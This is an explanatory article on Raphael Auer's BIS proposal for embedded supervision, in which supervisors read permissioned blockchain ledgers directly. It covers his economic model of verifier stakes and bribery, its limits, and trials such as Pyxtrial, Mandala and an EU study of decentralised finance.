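# Embedded supervision: Raphael Auer's proposal for automatic compliance monitoring and its use as a model for AI regulation

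## What Auer proposed and how it would work

Under embedded supervision, a supervisor checks whether financial firms obey the rules by reading the ledger on which a market records its trades, instead of waiting for the firms to send reports. Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, proposed it in *Embedded supervision* (2019), BIS Working Paper 811, revised in May 2022. The idea interests people who work on AI regulation because they face a similar difficulty. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that traditional compliance methods cannot keep up with AI systems, and that algorithms will have to handle compliance throughout a system's life.

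### Ledgers, tokens and supervisors

A ledger is a record of who owns what and who owes what to whom. In ordinary finance, a bank, an exchange or a registry keeps the ledger, and everyone else relies on its record. With a distributed ledger, many parties hold copies and update them by an agreed procedure. A blockchain is a distributed ledger that grows in batches of entries, called blocks. Each block refers to the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without also having to change every later block.

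Some entries are tokenised assets, or asset-backed tokens, which are digital claims on things outside the ledger, such as a bond, a building or a share in a company. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that carries out a deal automatically, such as by releasing a payment only when the security arrives. A stablecoin is a token designed to hold a steady value, usually against a currency such as the dollar.

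Auer bases his proposal on permissioned ledgers, which have the backing of the legal system and let an authority decide who can take part, unlike permissionless systems such as Bitcoin, which are open to anyone. He expects permissioned ledgers to see their first serious use in wholesale markets, where registered financial firms trade with one another and where, he says, over 90% of all payments take place.

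Auer also distinguishes regulation, which is writing the rules, from supervision, which is enforcing them. He wants regulation to stay neutral between technologies, so that the same rule applies to the same risk whether a firm uses a blockchain or paper records. But he argues that supervision should change along with the technology firms use.

### What it costs to ask the firms

A bank's staff must collect data on millions of transactions, add them up in several ways and deliver the results to managers, internal risk controllers and various public authorities. Some of this information must be ready at any moment. For example, a US rule requires larger insured banks to be able to identify every insured depositor immediately, in case they fail.

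Supervisors therefore have to choose between imposing more cost and accepting gaps in their data. Auer gives the example of Lehman Brothers. When the investment bank collapsed in 2008, the world's major financial institutions could not work out how much they stood to lose across its many subsidiaries. A more routine example is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets. The European Union implemented it using end-of-quarter snapshots, which gave banks a reason to rearrange their trading around those dates.

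The compliance burden is heaviest for small firms. Auer bases this on *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), in which three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed survey answers from 469 US banks about their spending in 2014. They compared compliance costs with noninterest expenses, which include salaries, premises and everything else a bank spends money on except interest.

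| Bank's assets | Compliance cost, share of noninterest expenses | Personnel part | Data-processing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| $100–250 million | 5.9% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| $250–500 million | 5.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 4.2% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| $1–10 billion | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Dahl, Meyer and Neely checked supervisors' confidential ratings of bank management and found no sign that larger banks spend less because they comply less well. They warn that small banks may have exaggerated their burden and that the banks that answered may not be typical. Siems and Ross, in *Too Small to Scale*, also found a heavier burden on small banks, using newer data from ten years of surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, up to 2024. The smallest quarter of community banks spent roughly 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on compliance,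 against 6% to 10% for the largest quarter. These figures are also the banks' own estimates.

So compliance seems to behave like a fixed cost, but it is much less clear how much of that cost a readable ledger would remove. Personnel makes up more than 60% of the total in the 2014 survey, and that total covers everything a bank does to comply, not just sending data to supervisors. Auer concedes the general point and does not estimate the saving.

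### What a block contains, and who may read it

In Auer's design the market's own ledger already holds the information that a supervisor needs. What remains of the compliance process is mostly a decision about who may see which part of it, and in how much detail. He illustrates this with a block in which party A buys a syndicated loan (one that several lenders share) from party B for $23.6 million. The entry has four parts:

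- **Transaction details.** These cover the parties, the asset, the price and any terms that affect present or future payments.
- **Digital signatures.** A and B each sign, which gives cryptographic evidence that both agreed.
- **Oracle references.** An oracle is an outside source whose data feed into the ledger. Here the entry points to the loan's credit ratings at Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.
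- **Regulatory access.** A list names the authorities that may see trades by A and B.

Firms do not want rivals to read their trades, so the ledger would normally be encrypted. A supervisor would get one of three views. The most detailed shows individual transactions, which a tax agency or a fraud investigator might need. The second shows only the total that each institution owes each of the others. The least detailed shows a firm's overall exposure, weighted by risk. In the Lehman example, supervisors would need the second view, and the ledger would also have to link every subsidiary to its parent.

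Cryptography would let supervisors check the totals without seeing the underlying data. Auer mentions Merkle trees, which allow someone to prove that a record belongs to a larger set without revealing the rest of the set, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on numbers while they stay encrypted. These tools worked for simple, predefined transfers when he wrote, but he called it an open question how far they could handle smart contracts. The law would also have to require firms to trade only on systems that give supervisors access.

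Supervisors in different countries could each apply their own rules to the same data. They could also set circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit payouts when some threshold is crossed. Auer mentions circuit breakers only in the caption to a diagram, but they are the only part of the design that would let supervisors intervene rather than just monitor.

### A capital ratio read from the ledger

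Auer's main example is Basel III, the international standard for how much capital a bank must hold against its risks. He describes the calculation only in words, so the numbers below are invented.

Take a bank that does all its business on ledgers. It holds $400 million of tokenised government bonds, $300 million of mortgages and $200 million of company loans, and it owes $865 million. Its capital is the difference between what it holds and what it owes, $35 million. Suppose that the rules give government bonds a risk weight of 0%, mortgages 50% and company loans 100%. Then:

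Risk-weighted assets = (0 × 400) + (0.5 × 300) + (1 × 200) = $350 million

Capital ratio = 35 ÷ 350 = 10%

The Basel minimum for total capital is 8%, before additional buffers, so the bank passes. The supervisor's software took the balances from the ledger and the weights from the rulebook, so nobody at the bank had to compile a return. Real capital rules define capital more strictly, but they require the same kinds of input.

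The supervisor can also repeat the calculation for hypothetical bad news. If rating agencies downgraded half of the company loans and the weight on that half rose to 150%, risk-weighted assets would grow to $400 million and the ratio would fall to 8.75%. Auer means this kind of test when he writes of testing a balance sheet against market movements in real time.

A similar calculation could show whether a stablecoin is fully backed, but only if the backing consists of tokens that themselves trade on a ledger. The calculation would not work for a coin backed by dollars in an ordinary bank account.

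### The four principles

Auer sets four conditions on embedded supervision. It must be part of a wider regulatory framework backed by effective courts and institutions. It suits only markets that reach economic finality, meaning that reversing a transaction will never be profitable. Its designers must account for how the market will react to being monitored, since a firm that knows the supervisor is reading the record has a new reason to tamper with it. And it should keep compliance costs low so that small firms can compete with large ones.

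The paper's most practical suggestions come from its requirement that supervision be cheap. Supervisors could publish free, open-source monitoring tools and press for ledgers that work with one another. Central banks, statistical offices and land registries could issue their data with a digital signature and a time stamp so that contracts can use it. This moves some of the work from firms to the state, and Auer acknowledges that regulators would have to acquire considerable technical skill.

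Auer also admits that a central operator could automate trading just as well, and that a decentralised system is not necessarily more efficient. The attraction of a distributed ledger is that it can run without such an operator. If a market already has a central operator, a supervisor could in principle ask it for the same access to the records and get much of the convenience without a blockchain. This arrangement would lack the feature that Auer finds new, a record whose reliability rests on the incentives of the people who maintain it.

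### The record and the thing recorded

Embedded supervision requires courts and institutions because there are limits to what any ledger can do. A ledger can prove that a token for a house passed from A to B, but not that the house exists, that A owned it, or that a court would let B move in. For those, a supervisor still needs a land registry and a legal system that treats the token as a valid claim. If a company's bond trades as a token and the company takes no part in that market, a court must still make the company pay the interest.

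Data from outside raise the same difficulty, which writers on blockchains call the oracle problem. A contract that copies an inflation-linked bond pays out according to whatever inflation figure enters the ledger, so a wrong figure leads to a wrong payment even if the contract runs as written. In the invented bank above, an inflated credit rating would produce an inflated capital ratio, even though every signature was valid. "The world is often too complex to be put into code," Auer writes. He proposes that the law should validate the oracles, the sources of outside data, and that there should be an arbitration process for cases where a source proves fraudulent or an interest-rate benchmark ceases to exist.

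The ledger identifies parties by cryptographic keys, so someone outside it must also establish which person or firm controls each key. Auer calls for a watertight system of customer checks, ideally coordinated globally.

The ledger also omits business conducted outside it. Suppose the invented bank makes another $100 million of loans to companies under ordinary paper contracts and borrows the same amount to fund them. Its capital is still $35 million, but its risk-weighted assets rise to $450 million, so its true capital ratio is 7.8%, below the minimum. The ratio calculated from the ledger is still 10%. This gap is one of Auer's reasons for keeping boards and senior managers fully responsible for compliance. They must report the firm's business outside the ledger, so part of the old reporting system survives.

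A blockchain can leave out much of what a supervisor needs to see. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) treats Auer's proposal as a promising response to failures such as that of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. But it also explains that most cryptocurrency trading happens off the blockchain, because blockchains are too slow for investors, who deposit their coins in wallets that an exchange manages. A supervisor reading the blockchain would have seen coins enter and leave FTX's wallets, but not the trades between customers or what FTX owed each of them, which were recorded in the company's own books.

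### Suptech, regtech and compliance by design

Suptech is technology that supervisors use, and regtech is technology that helps firms comply. Auer distinguishes embedded supervision from other suptech and regtech, which he describes as using machine learning or AI to monitor the industry more efficiently. Such tools can find patterns in the data that firms submit, but someone still has to vouch for their accuracy. Embedded supervision changes both the source of the data and the reason for trusting them.

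Writers on AI use these words more loosely. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, "automated compliance" means AI systems doing a firm's compliance tasks cheaply, which is closer to regtech than to anything Auer proposed. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes private regulators for AI, regulatory technology includes tools that "directly control or shape the business decisions" of regulated companies.

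That last meaning is close to compliance by design, in which a system checks or enforces the rules as it runs and may block a forbidden action. Under embedded supervision, if the invented bank buys a risky loan and its ratio drops below 8%, an official sees this and decides what to do. A strict form of compliance by design would block the purchase. Robert Mahari and Alex Pentland have proposed something similar for AI, which they call "regulation by design". In their example, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports it, a maker of self-driving cars would have to build public goals such as fewer accidents into the driving system.

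Automatic blocking raises problems that monitoring mostly avoids. Charoenwong, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Compliance*, point out that rules change while blockchain protocols are hard to alter, and that punishment by software without human review may violate due process. They cite a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, for the view that an algorithm may inform a decision but should not determine it. In Auer's scheme, the supervisor can keep the rule in its own software and revise it there, and an official makes the decision. His circuit breakers are the exception and would have both problems. Bad oracle data would be a problem for both blocking and monitoring.

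The two approaches can also differ in how much they reveal. Auer's proposal gives supervisors access to the market's ledger. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) describes a payment system in which users hold their own digital money, and signed attestations and audit records accompany the money as evidence of compliance. The ledger's operator does not need to know who paid whom.

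### The 2019 and 2022 versions

The paper first appeared with the subtitle "how to build regulation into blockchain finance". That week, in *BIS suggests regulators use blockchain for bank supervision*, Ledger Insights credited Auer with coining the phrase "embedded supervision". It stressed that he was writing about financial markets that might one day move to permissioned ledgers, not about the cryptocurrencies that were then escaping money-laundering rules.

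The 2022 revision replaced "blockchain finance" with "decentralised finance", the trade in financial products that run as smart contracts on ledgers such as Ethereum. Auer's 2019 text opens with the chance that distributed ledgers might improve supervision, while the revision opens with the threat of a "shadow financial system" of cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers. He also added market data, a list of the blockchains he counts as part of decentralised finance, and a closing suggestion that central banks might support these markets, once they are properly supervised, by issuing their own digital currencies. Both versions have the same four principles and the same economic model.

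The design covers less than the new subtitle suggests. Ethereum is permissionless, and much of decentralised finance has no regulated firm at its centre. Auer's scheme still assumes a permissioned market and, in his words, is useful only for transactions that involve regulated intermediaries. He also notes in the revised introduction that trading in this supposedly decentralised system is concentrated in centralised exchanges, where a supervisor who reads only the ledger would see least.

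## When a supervisor can trust the ledger: the economic model

In an ordinary market, once a regulated clearing house or registry has recorded a transfer, the buyer legally owns the asset and the seller cannot take it back. Auer's market has no such institution, and he points out that copying a record onto many computers does not make it reliable. A supervisor therefore needs another reason to believe that today's entries will still be there tomorrow. Auer's answer is economic finality, which requires that rewriting the ledger never be profitable.

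### Who would want to rewrite the ledger

Suppose that A sells B an option, the market moves, and A owes B $1 million. A cannot delete the contract, because verifiers have already confirmed the block that contains it. But A could pay those verifiers, privately and outside the ledger, to sign a rival version of the block that omits the contract. Everyone else who lost money on a contract in that block would also gain from replacing it, so the losers could pool their money to pay the bribe.

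To deter cheating, each verifier puts up a stake and loses it if they sign two conflicting blocks. The conflicting signatures prove guilt, and anyone can copy them into the ledger. Together, the stakes make up the verification capital. Each stake can be money on deposit or, in a market that relies on fines, the expected fine. A verifier who cheats also loses the fee for the block.

Auer assumes that verifiers will take any bribe larger than what they stand to lose. He also assumes that, if two versions of the ledger appear, traders will use the one with more verification capital behind it, and that nobody will put a contract into a block with too little capital to protect it. He concedes that traders might settle into other patterns of behaviour.

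The model has eight main quantities. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Contracts in each block | 100 |
| c | Largest possible loss on one contract | $1 million |
| β | Share of contracts still open after one period | 0.9 |
| v | Verifiers who confirm each block | To be found |
| s | Stake of each verifier | $1 million |
| f | Fee that each verifier earns on a block | To be found |
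| L | Number of blocks for which a stake stays locked | 10 |
| δ | Return that a verifier forgoes, per block | 0.1% |

The market adds one block per period. A contract closes when the two parties settle outside the ledger and cancel the entry. In the worked example, a tenth of the open contracts close each period, and any that remain close by the time the stakes are free again. If each period were a week, a return of 0.1% per block would be about 5% a year.

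### How much capital is enough

Take the latest block. One period after it joins the ledger, a share β of its contracts is still open. In the worst case, every one of those contracts has produced the largest possible loss, so the losers would gain βNc by wiping out the block. To do it they must pay each of the v verifiers at least s + f. The attack cannot make a profit if

βNc ≤ v(s + f)

In the worked example, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 100 × $1 million, or $90 million. The verifiers of each block must therefore together have at least $90 million to lose.

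To reverse several blocks at once, an attacker would have to bribe the verifiers of every block from the target onwards, because the blocks are linked. The second-latest block has only 81 open contracts left, worth at most $81 million to the losers, but its verifiers still have $90 million at stake. Adding that block to the attack costs $9 million more than it brings in. The third-latest has about 73 open contracts and would add a loss of $17.1 million. Reversing only the latest block is therefore the most profitable attack, so a single condition that makes it unprofitable can protect the whole ledger.

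### What the capital costs

Verifiers could invest their money elsewhere, so they need some payment for locking it up. Auer assumes that anyone with the stake can become a verifier. Competition then pushes the fee down to the point where verifying pays exactly as well as investing the stake at the rate δ for L blocks:

s + f = s(1 + δ)^L

In the worked case (1.001)^10 is 1.010045, so each verifier earns a fee of about $10,045 on a stake of $1 million. Putting this into the finality condition, with just enough capital to meet it, gives the number of verifiers:

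v = βNc / (s(1 + δ)^L) = $90,000,000 / $1,010,045 ≈ 89.1

The market needs 90, since it cannot have a tenth of a verifier. The traders pay for them, and dividing the total bill, vf, by the N contracts gives the fee on each contract:

Fee per contract = βc(1 − (1 + δ)^−L) = $900,000 × 0.009945 ≈ $8,951

Before rounding up the number of verifiers, this fee depends on neither s nor N. If each verifier staked $10 million, nine would be enough instead of 90, and the total capital would be about the same. Doubling the number of contracts would double the number of verifiers needed, but also the number of traders paying them. The fee rises with larger possible losses, a higher return elsewhere and a longer lock-up. Locking the stakes for 20 blocks instead of 10 would raise it to about $17,812.

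So traders can deter an attack worth $90 million by paying about $895,000 in fees per block. This is relatively cheap because honest verifiers get their stakes back, and traders only have to compensate them for the return they missed.

### Why reading the ledger makes it less secure

So far nobody is using the ledger for supervision. Once a supervisor does, a firm has another reason to get rid of a losing contract, because the loss may also put the firm in breach of a rule.

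Auer's example is a minimum capital requirement. A firm that can borrow at 2% to cover a loss of c pays 1.02c in all. If the loss takes its capital below the minimum, it has to raise equity instead, and if equity costs 6% it pays 1.06c. Hiding the loss from the supervisor would save the firm the difference, an extra gain that Auer calls r. Here r is 0.04c, or $40,000 on a loss of $1 million.

The latest block is now worth 0.9 × 100 × $1.04 million, or $93.6 million, to the attackers. The attack would be profitable even with 90 verifiers, who have about $90.9 million to lose. The supervisor's trust in the ledger has made it unsafe, though it was safe for the traders before.

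One remedy is to require more verification capital. The supervisor replaces c with c + r in both formulas, which gives 92.7 verifiers (93 in practice) and a fee of about $9,309 per contract. The fee rises by 4%, the same proportion as the possible gain. In return, the supervisor can read the ledger and apply the rules in real time.

The other remedy is to wait. The supervisor still sees every entry immediately but does not apply the rules to a block until some later blocks have joined the ledger. By then some of its contracts have closed while all of its stakes are still locked, so there is spare capital to absorb the extra temptation. With a delay of one block, a firm can gain r only by reversing the second-latest block, and it has to reverse the latest one too. The two together are worth β²N(c + r) + βNc to the attackers, and the verifiers of the two blocks stand to lose 2βNc. The attack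 does not pay as long as

r < c(1/β − 1)

The limit in the worked case is $111,111, well above $40,000, so a one-block delay is enough and the original 90 verifiers can stay. The next table compares the most attackers could gain with what the verifiers would lose, before rounding up the number of verifiers.

| Blocks reversed | Verifiers' loss | Gain, no supervision | Gain, real-time supervision without extra capital | Gain, one-block delay |
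|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | $90.0m | $93.6m | $90.0m |
| 2 | $180.0m | $171.0m | $177.8m | $174.2m |
| 3 | $270.0m | $243.9m | $253.7m | $250.1m |

Only real-time supervision without extra capital leaves a profitable attack, and only on the latest block. (In both versions of the paper, Auer's printed formulas for supervised markets sometimes omit the verifiers' fee, and the one for longer delays has its signs reversed. The results above follow from the finality and entry conditions.)

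The supervisor must wait longer when contracts close more slowly. If only 1% closed in each period, the limit for a one-block delay would drop to about $10,100, and the supervisor would need to wait three blocks. Auer notes that existing regulation works with a substantial lag, so a short delay would still be an improvement.

The delay is less effective if firms can anticipate a breach. Auer counts the extra gain r only once the supervisor applies the rules to a block, but a firm that expects a breach could bribe the verifiers earlier, while the block is still the latest one. It would then avoid the breach before it counts and, with the other losers, collect the full $93.6 million. Auer rules this out by assuming that the payoff on each contract is drawn afresh in every period, so a loss today doesn't help predict a loss when the rules apply. Real losses tend to last longer than that. For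 example, an option that is far out of the seller's favour on Monday usually still is on Tuesday. If firms look ahead, requiring more capital is a safer remedy than the delay.

### What the assumptions leave out

Auer's result is theoretical. He does not estimate c, β or δ for any real market, and he describes the condition as sufficient, so a ledger that falls short of it may still be safe. Some of his assumptions probably make the requirement stricter than necessary. Many verifiers would refuse a bribe, or would want much more than their stake to risk their reputation. He also allows for every contract in a block going wrong at once. If losses on different contracts were independent, he notes, the requirement would depend on the average loss rather than the largest. With losses spread evenly between zero and $1 million, that would halve the capital required in the worked case.

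Other assumptions make the ledger look safer than it may be. The condition requires a limit on losses. Auer's example is a put option, whose seller can never lose more than the agreed price, but his diagram of a ledger includes a call option, whose seller can lose an unlimited amount. He addresses this by requiring traders to keep enough money on the ledger to cover whatever they may owe. That also ties up capital, and the $8,951 fee does not include this cost.

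The limit on r is harder to defend. A slightly higher cost of funding is a mild penalty, but a bank that fell below its minimum might lose its licence. If the licence was worth $100 million to the bank's owners, they alone could afford to bribe all 90 verifiers. The incentive to falsify the record is therefore strongest when a bank is close to failing, which is also when a supervisor most needs the record to be right. The supervisor could set r high enough to cover such cases, but every trader would then pay for it, including those not subject to the rules.

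An attack may also bring gains that the ledger does not show. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, discusses sabotage, in which someone attacks a cryptocurrency to profit from its collapse, for example by betting that its price will fall. Bitcoin futures on one large US exchange were worth about $9 billion in April 2024, which gives an idea of the sums available. The same could happen in Auer's market if traders elsewhere could bet against it. A supervisor reading the ledger would not see those bets and could not include them when calculating how much capital is enough.

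The model also assumes that verifiers can enter freely, which may not hold in practice. Auer says his results hold as long as no verifier has market power, but he observes that a few companies or pools control most of the computing power behind the major cryptocurrencies. He suggests that supervisors may have to set standards that encourage new verifiers to enter.

### Who takes the stake away

Budish's main argument is about permissionless systems such as Bitcoin, which protects its ledger with computing power. An attacker only needs to control most of that power for a short time, so the system has to keep paying honest participants a lot relative to what an attack could bring in. In the paper's base case, protecting Bitcoin against a $40 billion attack would take all of global GDP.

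A given level of fees deters much larger attacks if attackers lose their capital as well as the running cost of the attack. Budish estimates that the improvement for Bitcoin is roughly 2,500 times. Verifiers who attack the ledger in Auer's model lose their capital, which is why the fees he calculates are so modest. But someone or something has to take that capital from them, which is difficult to do with software alone.

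*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) analyzes when a protocol can punish attackers by itself without also hurting honest participants. It presents a protocol that can do so, but only if the attackers hold less than two-thirds of the total stake and there is a known limit on how long messages take to arrive. Without a known limit on message delays, attackers who control a third of the stake can sell it and leave before anyone notices the fraud. Attackers with two-thirds or more can block their own punishment. The two-thirds threshold applies even to permissioned systems, if the system must also keep running when attackers hold nearly a third of the stake.

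To reverse one block in the worked case, attackers would have to bribe the verifiers of only one block in ten, so they might stay well below two-thirds. If a larger conspiracy reached two-thirds, an authority outside the ledger would have to confiscate the stakes. Auer's permissioned market has such an authority because the legal system behind it can make cheating verifiers pay. He writes that a version with fines would resemble today's arrangements, except that the fines would depend on cryptographic proof instead of legal argument.

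This answers the technical objection but makes the economic case for the design less clear. If a court can reliably take $1 million from a dishonest verifier, it can presumably also punish A for paying the bribe. Budish argues that courts are a cheap source of trust because the threat of punishment can deter fraud across a huge number of transactions without anyone going to court. In Auer's formula, by contrast, both the capital and the fee grow in proportion to the possible losses. Budish estimates that ordinary collateral backed by law probably costs less than 0.01% of transaction volume.

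Budish is not writing about embedded supervision, and he explicitly exempts permissioned ledgers because they are, in effect, well-designed databases. Auer accepts Budish's argument about cryptocurrencies and cites its first version, from 2018, among his reasons for looking beyond them to permissioned markets.

### False entries and a later model

So far, this section has considered attempts to rewrite a true record. Suppose instead that two firms sign a sham trade at an inflated price to make one of them look financially healthier. Both are happy with the entry, so neither will pay to reverse it, and the verifiers have confirmed a block with valid signatures. Adding more verifiers would not prevent this. In the embedded supervision paper, this is a job for the law and for the institutions that supply outside data.

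Auer later studied false entries with the economists Monnet and Shin. Their paper, *Distributed ledgers and the governance of money* (2021), models an economy in which some people supply goods on credit and a ledger records whether the recipients repay. It takes effort for the verifiers to find out what really happened before they vote on it. They can be lazy or take bribes to record something false.

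To keep such verifiers honest, the system must pay them more than their costs, so that they have something to lose by cheating. In the embedded supervision model, competition leaves verifiers with no more than they could earn elsewhere, and the stake alone keeps them honest. In the later model, a system with several verifiers also works only if they use the market themselves and so want it to keep going, whereas verifiers in the embedded supervision model are third parties.

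The later model is also less favourable to distributed ledgers in general. Auer and colleagues find that a central ledger is always best if the prospect of future income is enough to keep a single verifier honest. Several verifiers may be better when that prospect is too weak, but the market must then keep transactions smaller to limit the temptation to bribe them. The 2021 version, as quoted in Ledger Insights' *BIS explores potential for permissioned DLT to be corrupted*, found that "a centralised ledger is likely to be superior" unless the rule of law and contract enforcement are weak.

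That is awkward for embedded supervision, which cannot work without effective courts. The later paper suggests that a country with good enough courts for Auer's scheme would often do better with a central ledger, although it models credit rather than supervision and so does not directly overturn the earlier result. A supervisor could also read a central ledger, and would not need verification capital.

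## What trials in financial supervision have shown

Auer's model sets out when a supervisor could, in theory, trust a ledger. A few authorities have tried to read data from ledgers or to build rules into payment systems. Several trials have shown that software can read the data automatically, and three have shown that it can evaluate a rule using the data, at least in test conditions. None has shown that the results are reliable enough for enforcement, and no financial supervisor is known to rely on such a system today.

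| Trial | Data read | Rule checked | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory node (Boston, 2019) | None | None | A list of questions |
| LBChain (Lithuania, 2020) | Start-ups' test products | None | A sandbox for firms |
| Study of decentralised finance (EU, 2025) | Eight services on a public ledger | None | Read data |
| Pyxtrial (UK and BIS, 2024) | Coins in circulation, partly simulated reserves | Reserves cover the coins | Computed a rule |
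| Mandala (BIS and four central banks, 2024) | Banks' and central banks' own records | Sanctions and capital-flow limits | Computed a rule |
| Bermuda pilot (2026) | Test coins, reserve data from a custodian | Issuer's identity, reserves cover the coins | Computed a rule and blocked test transactions |

### The two projects that Auer cites

The Bank of Lithuania built LBChain as a sandbox, where firms can try out products with a regulator's guidance. OECD OPSI (2020), the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, describes it as a permissioned blockchain on which selected financial start-ups got regulatory and technical help. By the time its last stage ended in May 2020, 11 start-ups from eight countries had tested more than 10 products, according to nocash.ro (2020). The products included trading in unlisted shares, payments, credit default swaps and a regtech tool for reporting, according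 to TietoEvry, which helped build the platform.

The reporting tool comes closest to embedded supervision, but it helps firms produce reports, many of which Auer wants to make unnecessary. CoinGeek's *Bank of Lithuania plans wider role for blockchain platform* reported that the bank planned to launch the platform in late 2020 and was looking at uses in energy, transport and healthcare. These plans were for a service to companies and did not involve supervisors checking compliance from the ledger.

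The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston got less far. The Boston Fed's *Beyond Theory* covers two blockchain prototypes that its staff built only to learn about the technology. The staff then considered a supervisory node, a computer that would give a supervisor access to every channel of a simulated network. The Boston Fed's *A New Use Case* is mostly a list of questions about this node: how the network could limit it to the data it needs, whether someone could compromise it, and what happens when a single deal runs across several blockchains. The team had "no results on this use case yet" and did not mean to suggest that the Federal Reserve would use the technology in supervision. In April 2019, the Boston Fed's *Blockchain, the future, and the end of the Wild West* called for a discussion of supervisory nodes but added that the bank was not experimenting with them.

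### Reading Ethereum for the European Commission

The European Commission wanted data from a working market, so in October 2022 it invited bids to "develop, deploy and test" technology for supervising decentralised finance on Ethereum, as cryptonewz's *EU Commission Launches Proposal for Study of Automated DeFi Supervision* (2022) reported. The consultancy IBM Promontory did the work, and the Commission published its report as *Embedded supervision of decentralized finance* (2025). The consultants picked eight protocols, which are sets of smart contracts that together provide a service such as lending. They chose points of comparison with the supervision of ordinary finance, then wrote software to collect the protocols' data from the ledger.

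The software could extract basic transaction data and combine them into an accurate overall picture of the protocols, according to a newsletter summary of the study, also titled *Embedded supervision of decentralized finance*. But the data were more limited than those available for traditional markets, banks and insurers. The study therefore showed that a supervisor can read such a ledger, but it did not show that the supervisor can check whether a particular firm obeys a particular rule.

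One obstacle was that wallets are pseudonymous, so a supervisor cannot add up a firm's positions across all its wallets, which is necessary to calculate a capital ratio. The consultants also found a lack of standards and a need for staff who understand both traditional and decentralized finance. They suggested focusing on the largest protocols and collecting reference data to go with the ledger.

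The study's insurance cases show another difficulty, which is that someone has to decide which rules apply before software can apply them. Members of Nexus Mutual fund a shared pool and help decide on cover. The consultants found that products like this have little in common with conventional insurance, even when their websites make them look similar. Nexus Mutual checks the identity of all its members, so not all protocols have pseudonymous users. Another insurance protocol, Unslashed, shut down its website during the study after its developers fell out.

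Even a complete record may not reveal unfair trading. EBA and ESMA (2025), the EU's banking and securities authorities, describe how the people who assemble blocks can reorder transactions to profit at ordinary users' expense. They estimate these profits at $1.1 billion to $3 billion on Ethereum since 2020. Economic finality doesn't prevent this, because block assemblers can do it without reversing any transactions.

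### Checking the reserves behind stablecoins

For stablecoins, the rule to check is simpler. The issuer's assets must be worth at least as much as the coins it has issued. The BIS Innovation Hub, which runs the BIS's technology experiments, built a prototype called Pyxtrial with the Bank of England and described it in a 2024 report, *Monitoring the backing of stablecoins*.

Every hour, Pyxtrial collected the supply of five large stablecoins, including Tether and USDC, from five public blockchains. It followed 13 tokens in all, because it did not track every coin on every blockchain. Collecting this data was easy, and the whole system stored only about 120 megabytes a year, partly because it ignored individual payments.

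The reserves were much harder to measure. Issuers published figures every two weeks, monthly or quarterly, often using their own categories. To get hourly numbers, the team extrapolated from these figures and added random noise. Pyxtrial therefore showed that software can compute the rule, but it did not establish whether any of the five coins was fully backed. Auer's stablecoin example had left out coins like these, which are backed by conventional assets.

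If the ledger is more current than the issuer's latest asset report, the software can find a shortfall that does not exist. Suppose an issuer reports $10.1 billion of assets and $10 billion of coins at the end of March. In the next two weeks it sells $500 million of new coins and puts the money in the bank. The ledger now shows $10.5 billion of coins, but the latest report still shows $10.1 billion of assets, so the software finds a false shortfall of $400 million.

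The software can also make the opposite error and miss a shortfall. If customers instead redeem $500 million of coins and the issuer loses $300 million on its investments, the ledger shows $9.5 billion of coins against the same reported $10.1 billion in reserves. The software calculates a $600 million surplus, but the issuer has only $9.3 billion left, $200 million less than it needs to back the coins.

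The BIS Innovation Hub suggests ignoring small differences and making issuers report more often if they exceed a threshold. This would reduce false alarms, but a supervisor would still depend on the issuer's figures. Pyxtrial does not value the assets or judge their quality, and the Hub acknowledges that issuers could make their balance sheets look better than they are. Ledger Insights found that the tool mainly standardises data that the public can already see, though it had expected the tool to connect to the banks and custodians that hold the reserves.

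Supervisors could usefully compare the number of coins an issuer declares with the number on the blockchains. But even some facts about the coins are not on the ledger, such as whether the issuer still supports a token and whether holders can convert it. The Hub concludes that "a fully on-chain supervisory process is unlikely". It also says that regulators would need staff with new skills and that authorities might need legal agreements before sharing any confidential data. Pyxtrial remains a proof of concept and needs more testing before deployment.

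The Hub also connected Pyxtrial to Atlas, its platform for collecting transaction-level data on cryptoassets for central banks. Atlas sent Pyxtrial summary data about Bitcoin, which showed that two systems could exchange data from a ledger, but the test did not check compliance with a rule.

### Building rules into cross-border payments

Mandala is a test of compliance by design, since it checks a payment before the money moves. It takes its data from banks and central banks instead of a market's ledger. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024) reports on the first phase, which the Hub ran with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. The partners tested Mandala on two kinds of deal, a loan from Singapore to Malaysia and a South Korean company's purchase of unlisted debt from an Australian company.

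The sending bank starts by entering the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount. Mandala's software then draws up a list of the rules that apply and works through it:

- **Public sanctions lists.** The bank checks its client against the list and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that it ran the check on the right version of the list without seeing the client's details.
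- **Private sanctions lists.** The receiving bank may have its own list. The two banks compare the client with the list through multi-party computation, a method for calculating a joint result without either side revealing its data.
- **Capital-flow limits.** Some countries limit borrowing from abroad or require approval for it. A bank and the central bank use the same method to check a loan against the limit.

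For the last of these, suppose a Malaysian company may borrow up to 100 million ringgit from abroad (the numbers are again invented). The company already owes 80 million, according to the central bank's records, and a bank in Singapore wants to lend it another 15 million. Both sides learn from the computation that the loan is within the limit, without seeing each other's figures.

Once all the checks succeed, the proofs accompany the payment, and the receiving bank or a smart contract can verify them. The team tested this with two mock banks on an experimental version of Swift, the messaging network banks use for international payments, and also with a system for digital central bank money. Mandala can therefore apply certain rules and prove that it did so, while keeping the underlying data private. The first tool for joint calculations could not fully stop a dishonest participant from exposing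 data, so the team added a second tool that halts when it detects suspicious behaviour.

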